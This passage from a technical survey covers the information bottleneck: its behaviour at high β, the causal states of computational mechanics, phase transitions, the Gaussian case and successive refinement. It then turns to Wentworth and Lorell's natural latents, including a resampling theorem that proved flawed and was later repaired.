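How large β must be to separate the classes depends on how similar they are. In version B, the values 3 and 4 belong to different classes because their probabilities of Y = 1 differ by 0.001, but the best encoder doesn't begin to separate them until β reaches about 640,000. Over a very wide range of β below that, the bottleneck returns almost exactly the two classes of version A, although the minimal sufficient statistic of version B has three. If the probabilities are frequencies from a finite sample, such small differences are mostly noise, and taking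 β to the limit would reproduce it.

### Targets that X determines

The blurring argument fails if x can produce outcomes that never occur in the wrong cluster. The divergence is then infinite, and the encoder equation gives that cluster a probability of exactly zero. More generally, the formula for L(T) − L(S) implies that S is optimal at a given β if and only if, for every distribution over the classes, Y would resolve on average at least a share 1/β of the uncertainty about the class. In version A, this share approaches zero as the distribution approaches certainty about the class, so no finite β meets the condition. If Y is a copy of X that is erased with probability ε, Y always resolves a share 1 − ε of the uncertainty, so S is optimal for every β ≥ 1/(1 − ε).

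When Y = f(X), Y resolves all of the uncertainty, because the classes are the values of f. The optimum for β above 1 also follows in two steps. Relevance never exceeds rate, so

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(T;Y).

Since 1 − β is negative and I(T;Y) is at most H(Y), the right-hand side is at least (1 − β)H(Y). The representation T = f(X) attains this bound because its rate and relevance both equal H(Y). This T is the minimal sufficient statistic, so the bottleneck recovers it exactly for every β above 1.

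The drawback is that, as in the earlier example of image labels, a scan through β skips the points inside the sloped part of the curve. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2019) pointed out this problem in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*. It affects many classification tasks because the input often determines the label. The lowest attainable L is 0 for β ≤ 1 and (1 − β)H(Y) for β > 1. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) traces the problem to the single kink at β = 1.

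Kolchinsky and colleagues' remedy is to square the rate. Their objective is equivalent to minimising

I(X;T)² − βI(T;Y).

On the sloped line, the rate and the relevance both equal r, so the objective becomes r² − βr, which is lowest at r = β/2. For a one-bit label, β = 0.5 gives a rate of 0.25 bits, β = 1 gives 0.5 bits, and any β of 2 or more gives the full bit. Each point on the slope now has its own β. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* extends this approach from the square to other increasing, strictly convex functions of the rate.

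The squared objective finds the intermediate points, but they may not be useful. One can reach any of them by reporting f(X) with some probability and a blank otherwise, which doesn't group similar labels together or discover any structure in X. Kolchinsky and colleagues list these trivial solutions as a separate caveat, which changing the objective does not remove.

They also show that approximately the same difficulties appear when Y is almost a function of X. In the noisy-bit example, where Y differs from X one time in ten, β had to rise from 1.56 to 2.72 to reach 95 per cent of the available relevance. If Y differs from X one time in a hundred, β has to rise only from 1.04 to 1.20 to reach 94 per cent. A scan over evenly spaced values of β would easily miss the whole curve.

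### Causal states

Researchers in computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store information, arrived at the minimal sufficient statistic independently. James Crutchfield and Karl Young, who founded the field in 1989, took a process that produces a sequence of symbols and grouped two past sequences together if both lead to the same probabilities for all future sequences. These groups are called the causal states of the process, though they are defined only by prediction, not by what would happen under an intervention. The causal state is the minimal sufficient statistic of the past about the future (James, Mahoney and Crutchfield, 2017, *Trimming the Independent Fat*).

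In one simple process, a 0 is always followed by a 1, while a 1 is followed by either symbol with equal probability. Only the last symbol of the past matters for prediction, so there are two causal states. Two thirds of the symbols are 1s, so the entropy of the state is 0.92 bits. This is the statistical complexity of the process, the amount of memory that an optimal predictor needs. The past shares only 0.25 bits of information with the future. With the past as X and the future as Y, the bottleneck curve therefore ends at a rate of 0.92 bits and a relevance of 0.25 bits. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) also identifies the statistical complexity with the end point of the curve.

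Soon after the bottleneck appeared, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) argued in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* that it should return the causal states as β goes to infinity, but they were unsure whether the alternating algorithm still works in that limit. They also found the same partition in the work of the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who had proposed it in 1971 as part of an account of scientific explanation.

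*Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) proves that the bottleneck recovers the minimal sufficient statistic as β goes to infinity. In the encoder equation, the weight of every other state relative to the closest one shrinks exponentially with β, so in the limit each past goes to the state whose predictions are closest to its own. If the number of states is unrestricted, every past can be assigned to a state with zero divergence, and pasts with identical predictions end up together. The proof assumes that one state is strictly closest. If two states make identical predictions, the encoder may divide a group of pasts between them at random, which adds irrelevant noise, as in the coin example.

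Other partitions predict as well as the causal states, for instance one that keeps the last two symbols instead of one. Still and colleagues calculate that such a partition scores lower on the objective than the causal states by its extra entropy divided by β. In the example, keeping two symbols takes 1.58 bits instead of 0.92, so at β = 100 the difference is 0.0067 bits. Without the rate term, all perfect predictors tie, so the objective must give the rate some weight, however small, to single out the minimal sufficient statistic.

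The example also shows that, at a finite β, blurring can go in one direction only. A 0 can follow a past that ends in 1 but not a past that ends in 0, so the encoder never encodes a past ending in 1 as one ending in 0. The reverse error has a divergence of only one bit, and at β = 10 the encoder makes it for about 0.2 per cent of the pasts that end in 0.

Shalizi and Crutchfield regarded the linear trade-off and the choice of β as ad hoc. They recommended the bottleneck for lossy compression and causal states for describing the structure of a natural process. Still and colleagues replied that the limit result greatly strengthens the case for the linear trade-off. The result shows that the trade-off leads to the right partition as the penalty on memory approaches zero, but it gives no reason to prefer one finite β over another.

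## What happens between the two ends of the curve?

The best T changes form at certain critical values of β, known as phase transitions or bifurcations. At small β, it carries no information. As β rises, it forms two clusters, which split further at higher critical values. If the curve is strictly concave, rate and relevance rise continuously through these transitions, even though the number of clusters jumps.

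### The first split

Consider an encoder that almost ignores X, p(t|x) = p(t)[1 + εg(t)h(x)], where ε is small and the functions g and h average to zero. To second order in ε, its rate is proportional to the variance of h(X). Its relevance is proportional, with the same factor, to the variance of E(h(X)|Y), the average of h(X) given Y. This encoder therefore beats one that discards everything if

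β > Var[h(X)] / Var[E(h(X)|Y)].

The lowest value of the right-hand side over all functions h is 1/ρₘ², where ρₘ is the maximal correlation, the highest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) derive this condition and relate it to ρₘ in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*. For the noisy bit, ρₘ = 0.8, which gives the threshold of 1.56 found earlier.

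When β exceeds 1/ρₘ², the best T always carries information, but it can start to do so at a lower β. The exact threshold is the reciprocal of the highest relevance per bit of rate that any encoder achieves, and that encoder need not resemble one that ignores X. Suppose X is 1 only one time in a hundred, and Y again differs from X with probability 0.1. The maximal correlation is now 0.26, so the condition above gives β = 15.2. But an encoder that rarely sends a particular value of T, and almost only when X = 1, obtains 0.37 bits of relevance per bit of rate, so it does better than discarding everything once β exceeds 2.72. Between 2.72 and 15.2, the encoder that discards everything is a local optimum but not the best one, and an algorithm that starts close to it returns to it.

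Wu and colleagues also observed the threshold in neural networks. They trained variational bottleneck models to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20 per cent of the labels. Below β = 3.25 the models did no better than guessing, and above it their accuracy rose sharply. If the image identifies the digit and both digits are equally common, the formula gives a threshold of 1/0.6², or 2.78. The variational objective only bounds the true one, which may explain the difference. With much noisier labels the threshold was around 500, so a value of β that works on one data set can produce an empty representation on another.

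### Later splits

Each cluster t defines a smaller bottleneck problem, with X and Y distributed as they are among the cases assigned to t. In *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, Wu and Fischer (2020) prove that a cluster becomes unstable when β exceeds 1/ρₘ(t)², where ρₘ(t) is the maximal correlation between X and Y within that cluster. The next transition comes when β reaches the lowest of these thresholds. At each transition, T captures the strongest dependence between X and Y that it had missed.

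For example, let X consist of two independent fair bits, and let Y be a noisy copy in which the first bit is wrong with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.3, so the correlations are 0.8 and 0.4. The best encoder treats the two bits separately. For any T, L is at least the sum of L for the first pair (X₁, Y₁) with summary T and L for the second pair (X₂, Y₂) with summary (T, Y₁), so a joint encoder cannot beat the two separate optima. T therefore has one cluster up to β = 1/0.8² = 1.56, two clusters up to β = 1/0.4² = 6.25, and four clusters after that. At β = 2.72, T already has 0.506 bits of relevance, all from the first bit. This rises only to 0.531 bits by the second transition, where T gives the wrong value for the first bit only once in 59,000 cases.

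Some researchers read such plateaus as a sign of how many distinct features the data contain. *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) applies a bottleneck to gene regulation and varies the number of components of T instead of β. For a gene under simple repression, the information stops rising at two components, matching the number of distinct transcription factors (proteins that bind to DNA and regulate the gene). The plateaus are less clear when the dependencies have similar strengths, because the next split begins before the previous one has saturated.

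Wu and Fischer conjecture that a classification problem with |Y| labels has at most |Y| − 1 transitions. This is false in general. In version B of the earlier table, Y has two values, so the conjecture allows only one transition, but the first split occurs at β ≈ 2 and another at about 640,000, where the values 3 and 4 separate. The conjecture is more plausible if all inputs of the same true class have the same distribution over Y, as in their image experiments with random label noise. On four classes of handwritten digits, their method predicted three transitions. The classes became learnable in order of increasing label noise, as the theory predicts, and two of the three transitions occurred close to their predicted positions. The noisiest class became learnable earlier than predicted. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method found nine transitions. Many of these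 matched visible jumps, but the method seemed to miss some of the later jumps.

The transitions also slow computation. In an example with a binary Y and five inputs, Piran and colleagues found that the number of iterations the alternating algorithm needs diverges at the critical points. People who scan β in steps therefore have to run the algorithm longest near these points, where the solution changes most.

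### The Gaussian bottleneck

For jointly Gaussian X and Y, *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) gives all the transitions and the whole curve in closed form. The best T is then also Gaussian and can be written as T = AX + ξ, where A is a matrix and ξ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each direction, so the problem reduces to finding A for each β.

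The directions come from canonical correlation analysis, which Harold Hotelling introduced in the 1930s. It finds the linear combination of the X variables and the linear combination of the Y variables that have the highest correlation with each other, then the best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For jointly Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent, so the problem splits into separate pairs with correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, and the argument for the two bits applies again. The directions are the left eigenvectors of Σ(X|Y)Σ(X)⁻¹, the covariance of X given Y times the inverse of the covariance of X, with eigenvalues λ = 1 − ρ².

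For one pair, scale X to variance 1 and write T = aX + ξ. Then

I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + a²)

I(T;Y) = ½ log₂[(1 + a²) / (1 + a²(1 − ρ²))].

Setting the derivative of L with respect to a² to zero gives

a² = (βρ² − 1) / (1 − ρ²).

This is positive only if β > 1/ρ². Below that value the best choice is a = 0, and T contains only noise in this direction. Above it, substituting a² gives

rate = ½ log₂[(β − 1)ρ²/(1 − ρ²)]

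relevance = rate − ½ log₂(βρ²).

If X and Y are correlated along two directions, with ρ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the first enters the representation at β = 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23 and the second at β = 1/0.25 = 4. X has 1.41 bits of information about Y, 1.20 from the first direction and 0.21 from the second.

| β | Rate, ρ = 0.9 (bits) | Rate, ρ = 0.5 (bits) | Total relevance (bits) | Share of I(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
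| up to 1.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.84 | 0 | 0.99 | 70% |
| 6 | 2.21 | 0.37 | 1.14 | 81% |
| 10 | 2.63 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 89% |
| 100 | 4.36 | 2.52 | 1.39 | 99% |

The stronger direction already carries 1.84 bits when the weaker one appears. After that, both rates rise with β and the gap between them stays at 1.84 bits, because β enters both formulas through the same factor, β − 1. An optimal encoder first describes the strong direction in increasing detail, and starts describing the weak direction once another bit about it adds as much relevant information as another bit about the strong one.

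The dimension of T jumps from 1 to 2 at β = 4, but the information curve has no kink there, because the new direction enters with weight a = 0 and the slope of the curve is 1/β on both sides. If T could have only one dimension, its curve would match the optimal curve up to a relevance of 0.99 bits, then fall below it and level off at 1.20 bits.

Canonical correlation analysis uses the same directions as the bottleneck, but it uses a significance test to decide how many to keep and weights each one by its correlation. In the bottleneck, β sets both the number of directions and their weights, and the weights depend strongly on the gaps between the correlations. In *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2023) replaced mutual information with measures based on other divergences and found a similar series of transitions, so the pattern is not specific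 to mutual information.

### Can a coarse solution be computed from a finer one?

In the Gaussian case, raising β adds detail to T without discarding any. Let T₁ = a₁X + ξ₁ be the optimum at one β and T₂ = a₂X + ξ₂ the optimum at a higher β, with a₂ > a₁. Multiplying T₂ by a₁/a₂ and adding fresh noise of variance 1 − (a₁/a₂)², without further access to X, gives a variable that has the same joint distribution with X as T₁.

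In information theory, successive refinement holds for two rates if some optimal T₁ at the lower rate can be computed, possibly with added randomness, from some optimal T₂ at the higher rate. Someone who has already stored T₁ can then reach the curve again by adding bits to it, using no more bits in total than encoding T₂ directly would.

Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023) prove successive refinement for three cases in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*. It holds for Gaussian vectors of any dimension, and for any two rates when X and Y are both binary. It also holds when X fully determines Y, but that proof relies on the trivial solutions described earlier, where a coarser solution just has more blanks.

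To avoid such trivial solutions, Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, give each component of X its own bottleneck and penalise the sum of the rates. In a logic circuit with ten binary inputs, this produced a sequence of approximations that used all ten inputs, then eight, and finally only the most influential one. Each set was the most informative of its size. This is a single small circuit, chosen so that they could check every subset. The method also gives up the bottleneck's optimal rate to obtain levels that people can interpret.

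Outside the three proven cases, refinement often fails. Suppose X has three values, so that the distribution p(x|t) for each cluster t of T is a point in a triangle. If T₁ is computed from T₂, every p(x|t₁) is a weighted average of the distributions p(x|t₂), so the points of T₁ lie inside the shape spanned by the points of T₂. While T has two clusters, this shape is a line segment through p(x), because the two distributions average to p(x). The segment for a higher β can contain the one for a lower β only if both have the same direction. At the first split, the direction depends on the function of X with the maximal correlation. Further from the split, other terms also affect the direction, and the segment usually turns.

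Charvin and colleagues tested this numerically on randomly drawn distributions with three values each for X and Y. In most examples, refinement failed as long as the finer T had only two clusters, even where the clusters moved along an almost straight path. When a third cluster appeared, the segment between the two clusters widened into a triangle. This triangle often contained the coarser solutions, in some examples immediately and in others only at a much higher rate.

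Charvin and colleagues also measured the size of the failure as the information about X that T₁ holds and T₂ lacks, using the joint distribution of T₁ and T₂ that makes it smallest. They report this loss as a percentage of the information about X that T₁ and T₂ hold together. In the six examples they describe in detail, the largest loss over all pairs of rates was between 0.31 and 2.03 per cent. It never exceeded 5.4 per cent in any example, including some with up to 20 values of X and 10 of Y. The loss often dropped when the finer variable, T₂, passed a critical point. These are small random problems, and they don't have a general bound, so the loss could be larger on structured data.

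By a theorem of David Blackwell and others, T₁ can be computed from T₂ if and only if T₂ is at least as useful as T₁ for every decision that depends on X, whatever the rewards and the distribution of X. So when refinement fails, even slightly, the coarser summary is better than the finer one for some decision, although the finer one has more information about both X and Y. That decision may have little to do with Y.

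Refinement can fail completely if the target changes between the two stages. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) takes two independent variables X₁ and X₂ as the source. If the target is X₁ at one stage and X₂ at the other, each optimal summary contains no information about the other stage's target, so neither summary helps to compute the other.

### Approximate minimal sufficient statistics

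Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the bottleneck's solutions as approximate minimal sufficient statistics. An exact minimal sufficient statistic is defined by the fact that it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. The approximations lose this property as well as some relevance. The natural counterpart at a finite β would be a T that can be computed, perhaps with added noise, from every summary with at least the same relevance. In general no such T exists, even though the bottleneck's T has the lowest rate of all these summaries.

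Between the two ends of the curve, an optimal summary can be a noisy version of all the relevant bits rather than an exact copy of some of them. For example, let X be two independent fair bits, and let Y be a copy of X in which each bit is independently flipped with probability 0.1. A summary that keeps only the first bit has a rate of 1 bit and a relevance of 0.531 bits. A summary T that reports both bits, but flips each independently with probability 0.133, has the same relevance at a rate of only 0.87 bits. This T is on the curve. It can't be computed from the first bit alone, because half of its information is about the second.

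Every sufficient summary preserves the distinctions made by the minimal sufficient statistic, but summaries that may lose 0.531 bits can differ in which distinctions they lose. One drops the second bit, another drops the first, and a third blurs both, so they need not have anything in common.

One can replace X by the minimal sufficient statistic S before solving the problem, so every point on the curve has an optimal T that can be computed from S, and hence from every sufficient statistic. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* proves this for very general variables, including continuous ones. All levels of the hierarchy can therefore be derived from the sufficient end of the curve, but a level in the middle need not be derivable from the level just above it. Rate and relevance order the levels, which are nested summaries only if successive refinement holds.

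A level may also contain several unrelated optimal summaries. If X is two fair bits and Y is an exact copy of X, either bit alone is a summary with a rate and a relevance of 1 bit. Both summaries lie on the curve, as does one that records only whether the two bits are equal. Two people who each find a best one-bit summary of X can thus end up with summaries that share no information.

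## How do fixed error thresholds define an approximate abstraction?

John Wentworth and David Lorell looked for conditions under which two people cannot end up with unrelated summaries of the same system. They call a variable a natural latent if it satisfies certain independence conditions to within ε bits, where ε is a threshold fixed in advance. If both people assign the same probabilities to what they observe, two natural latents of the system determine each other to within a few times ε bits.

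### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂. The models agree on the joint distribution p(x₁,x₂). Each model also contains a latent, a variable other than X₁ and X₂ that helps explain them, and the two latents may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. If it is, his concept contains hers. They have in mind translation between people, between an old scientific theory and its successor, and between humans and AI systems.

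They place one restriction on both agents, which is that the latent must explain all the dependence between the observables. This condition is called mediation:

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be two batches of flips of a coin whose bias Λ is unknown. The batches are dependent, because many heads in one make many heads in the other more likely, but they are independent given Λ.

The other condition, redundancy, requires that each observable alone determines the latent:

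H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant in this sense if any small patch of the frame shows it. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant regions have the same temperature, and their molecules are otherwise independent.

Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The "only if" direction has a short proof. Bob may use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he may also use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The "if" direction is the main theorem, proved below.

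The approximate version of mediation allows I(X₁;X₂|Λ) to be as large as ε. Redundancy has two approximate versions:

- Deterministic: H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε. Each observable nearly fixes the value of Λ.
- Stochastic: I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε. Someone who has seen one observable learns almost nothing more about Λ from the other.

The deterministic version implies the stochastic one, because H(Λ|X₁) = I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + H(Λ|X₁,X₂). The last term is the randomness in Λ that remains when both observables are known. Attaching an unrelated coin toss to an exact natural latent leaves its stochastic errors at zero but raises its deterministic errors to one bit. Under the stochastic definition, which an earlier version of *Natural Latents* used, Alice's latent is only a stochastic function of Bob's, so he can generate a variable with the same statistical relation to the observables but can't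 work out the value Alice has.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant, meaning that either observable alone determines it. If some value of Λ left two values of Λ′ possible, X₁ and X₂ would still share information about Λ′ once Λ was known, which contradicts mediation. So Λ determines Λ′. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) compares the mediator to a pipe between the observables, since anything present at both ends must have passed through it.

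With errors, the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ splits into two parts:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁).

The second part is at most H(Λ′|X₁), because additional knowledge never increases average uncertainty. To bound the first part, replace Λ′ by the pair of Λ′ and X₂, which can only increase the information about X₁, and split the result with the chain rule:

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂).

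The first term on the right is the mediation error, and the second is at most H(Λ′|X₂). Together this gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Here ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red the larger of the two redundancy errors of Λ′.

Three properties of a natural latent Λ follow. Every other mediator determines Λ, so it is the smallest mediator. Λ determines every other redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. Any two natural latents determine each other. The first property corresponds to minimality among sufficient statistics, which the bottleneck's solutions generally lose in the middle of the curve. With thresholds, all three properties still hold to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

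The guarantee is an average in bits, but it also limits the chance of error. By a standard inequality, if a variable has H bits of remaining uncertainty, a guess at its most likely value is wrong with probability at most H/2. A bound of 0.1 bits therefore means that Bob can name the value of Alice's latent at least 95 per cent of the time. A small chance of error does not guarantee a small number of bits, because even rare errors can leave many bits of uncertainty when the variable has very many possible values.

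Errors also add along a chain. If Bob's latent B determines Alice's latent A to within 0.1 bits, and a third agent's latent C determines B to within 0.1 bits, then C determines A to within 0.2 bits, because H(A|C) ≤ H(B|C) + H(A|B). Wentworth and Lorell prove similar rules for whole networks of variables. They write each assumption as a factorisation of the joint distribution and measure its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the factorised one. When an argument combines several factorisations whose variables can be put in one common order, the errors of its steps add.

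Beyond two observables, the bound grows with their number. For a thousand die rolls, Wentworth and Lorell therefore advise against treating each roll as an observable. Splitting the rolls into two groups of 500 gives a much better bound.

### The median of a thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work out one numerical example. Someone flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median (whether heads or tails was more common), and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias Λ has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

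The bias mediates exactly, so ε_med = 0. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch nearly determines the first batch's median, because the two medians are unlikely to differ unless the bias is close to one half. Summing over all possible pairs of head counts gives H(Λ′|X₂) = 0.058 bits. This is plausible because a thousand flips fix the bias to within about 0.03. A range of 0.03 on either side of one half has a prior probability of 0.06, and within it the median is uncertain by up to one bit.

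The theorem then bounds the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, by 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave halving this bound as an exercise. The inequality with separate redundancy errors halves it, since one error is 0 and the other is 0.058. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits. It is smaller than 0.058 by a factor of √2 because the second batch only estimates the bias, with an error as large as the chance variation in the first batch.

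The median is a good redundant variable but not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits, and about 2.9 of them remain after you know the median, since it doesn't distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9. The bias itself mediates between the batches but isn't redundant. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) shows that the second batch always adds about half a bit about the bias to what the first revealed. However long the batches are, the second doubles the sample and so halves the variance of the estimate, which adds ½ log₂ 2 bits. Rounding the bias doesn't solve the problem either. If Λ records only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias, its redundancy error is about 0.3 bits and its mediation error about 1 bit.

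### When do natural latents exist?

An exact natural latent requires that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) in every possible case for some functions f₁ and f₂, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent given this common value. In a table of the joint probabilities, the possible pairs then form separate blocks, X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block, and the natural latent is the block's label.

A little noise destroys this structure. In an example from *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026), X₁ is a fair bit, and X₂ is a copy of X₁ 99% of the time and an independent fair bit otherwise. All four pairs of values are possible, so there is only one block and its label carries no information, even though the observables share 0.955 bits. Minimal sufficient statistics are fragile in the same way.

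With an error threshold ε, a latent variable Λ can count as natural without meeting the conditions exactly. In the noisy copy, taking Λ = X₁ gives a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of 0.045 bits, so Λ qualifies for any ε above 0.045 bits. When the observables are noisy, however, there is a level below which the two errors cannot both fall.

The approximation errors are small when the latent has a few well-separated values. Suppose a coin comes from one of two equally common types, one landing heads 30 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. After 100 flips, the remaining uncertainty about the type is about 0.00006 bits, and the flips are independent given the type. The type is therefore an excellent natural latent for two batches of 100 flips. No latent comes close to this accuracy when the bias can take a continuous range of values. Wentworth and Lorell also expect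 natural latents in processes where one feature almost never changes over some period while everything else becomes thoroughly mixed. The slow feature is then the natural latent between the state at the start and the state at the end.

### Tiny mixtures

The theorems allow error in mediation and redundancy, but they require Alice and Bob to agree exactly on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that near agreement, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is not enough.

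A channel takes a million random bits X₁ as input and outputs X₂. Alice is almost sure that the channel works, so that X₂ = X₁, but she gives probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to it being broken and the output being unrelated noise. Bob is almost sure that it is broken and gives probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working. The divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, because it takes 50 bits of evidence to turn odds of one in 2⁵⁰ into even odds.

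For Alice, X₁ is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and its only error is the uncertainty about X₁ given X₂, which is 2⁻⁵⁰ times a million bits, or about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the empty latent is natural. It satisfies redundancy exactly, and its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit. So two agents whose distributions diverge by 50 bits have natural latents that differ by a million bits. The gap can grow exponentially with the divergence. If the unlikely case has prior 2⁻ᵐ and the channel carries 2^(m/2) bits, the divergence is about m bits, the errors are about 2^(−m/2), and the latents differ by 2^(m/2) bits.

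Several readers objected in the discussion that this might be the correct behaviour. A short scientific paper can overturn a theory of the brain, and its readers' concepts should change when it does. Others suggested that a sensible agent would keep the two hypotheses apart, each with its own latent. These are fair points about a divergence of 50 bits, but the problem also occurs at much smaller divergences. If Bob gives a probability of 0.999 to a working channel, he nearly agrees with Alice, and the divergence is at most 0.04 bits in either direction. Yet the redundancy error of X₁ is a billionth of a bit for Alice and 1,000 bits for Bob.

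In this example, however, Alice and Bob could have chosen a better latent. Let Γ equal X₁ if the two strings are identical, and let it be blank otherwise. Given X₁, the only uncertainty about Γ is whether it is blank. Its errors are below 10⁻¹³ bits for both original agents, and at most 0.011 bits for the Bob who trusts the channel. The counterexample therefore shows that agents with slightly different probabilities may pick natural latents that do not match, but not that they have no matching ones.

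The post proposes a general construction of this kind, which resamples each observable from its distribution given the others and uses the new values as the latent. In the channel example, the two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but what they imply about the observables differs by only about 100 bits on average. A proof for the general case exists, but its bound includes the number of observables as a factor, and the post calls the bound mediocre. In the later discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reply concedes that the theorems are still not robust to approximate agreement.

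### Resampling

In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell claimed that resampling a latent could remove one of its redundancy errors while keeping the other small. Suppose both stochastic redundancy errors of a latent Λ are at most ε, and Λ is replaced by Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂. Since Λ′ depends on X₂ alone, X₁ adds no information about it once X₂ is known, so that redundancy error is exactly zero. Intuitively, the other error should stay small because Λ contained almost the same information about X₁ as about X₂. Their theorem was that it rises to at most 9ε.

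The proof began by replacing Λ with a variable that equals Λ with some small probability and is blank otherwise. This multiplies all the errors by the same factor, so it seemed enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors. For two very similar distributions P and Q, the divergence is approximately 2Σ(√P − √Q)², which is a squared distance. By the triangle inequality, three steps of length √ε lead at most 3√ε away, so the squared distance is at most 9ε.

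Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake in October 2025. Blanking out the latent makes the probabilities small but leaves their ratios unchanged, and the approximation requires ratios close to one. Suppose an outcome has probability z under P and z/100 under Q, and the rest of the probability goes to one other outcome. Even for very small z, the divergence is about 3.6z nats, while the approximation gives 1.6z. Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and with Lorell they then found others in which that factor has no upper limit.

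For example, let X₁ be a fair bit, and let X₂ be a copy of it, except that a 0 becomes a 1 one time in a million. Let Λ be 0 if X₁ = 0, and the result of a fair coin toss if X₁ = 1. Given X₁, X₂ adds no information about Λ. Given X₂, X₁ adds about 0.5 millionths of a bit. Now draw Λ′ from X₂ instead. In the rare cases where X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1, Λ′ is 1 half of the time, whereas Λ is always 0 when X₁ = 0. Seeing Λ′ = 1 after X₁ = 0 is a surprise of about 21 bits. The redundancy error rises to 5.1 millionths of a bit, ten times the original. If the copying error occurs one time in a trillion, the factor is 20, and it keeps growing as the error becomes rarer. The original bound averages over the distribution of Λ, so it hardly constrains events that are possible only with Λ′.

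Wentworth and Lorell wrote at the time that they were more than 80 per cent sure that a large part of their theory had a fatal flaw. They soon recovered a weaker result, that redrawing the latent first from X₁ and then from X₂ moves the joint distribution away from the original by no more than the sum of the two redundancy errors. This result does not bound the redundancy error of the new latent, which was the subject of the failed theorem.

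Lorell, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), repaired the theorem itself by changing the measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q is the average of the divergences of P and of Q from the distribution halfway between them. Its square root is a true distance, so the triangle inequality is available without any approximation. If the redundancy errors are ε₁ and ε₂ and the mediation error is ε_med, all measured in this way, drawing the latent again from X₁ makes the first error zero. It leaves the others at most at

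(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)².

Both are at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med). If all three errors equal ε, both bounds are 9ε, with the same factor of 9 as in the failed theorem.

The new measure has drawbacks. The square roots of the errors add, so the error after k steps of size ε can reach k²ε, compared with kε under the Kullback–Leibler rules. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also never exceeds one bit. This helps with the tiny mixtures, since Alice and Bob are then almost as far apart as two agents can be, and nobody would expect their latents to match. But it also means that a latent missing two bits of shared information has an error not much smaller than one missing a million bits. Lorell left open which measure the theory should use.

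### From stochastic to deterministic latents

The resampling theorem was meant to support a larger result: whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors also exists. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, because this only requires finding three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Deterministic latents allow shorter proofs and give both agents a value they can agree on.

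In the exact case, a stochastic natural latent can only exist if the joint probabilities form blocks, and the block's label is then a deterministic natural latent. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives an example of the approximate case. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Given the temperature, neither gives much information about the other, and given either one, the other adds little information about the temperature. You can't tell the temperature from looking at the mirror, so temperature is only a stochastic latent. The deterministic candidate is whether the room is warm enough for the mirror to fog, which works if goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.

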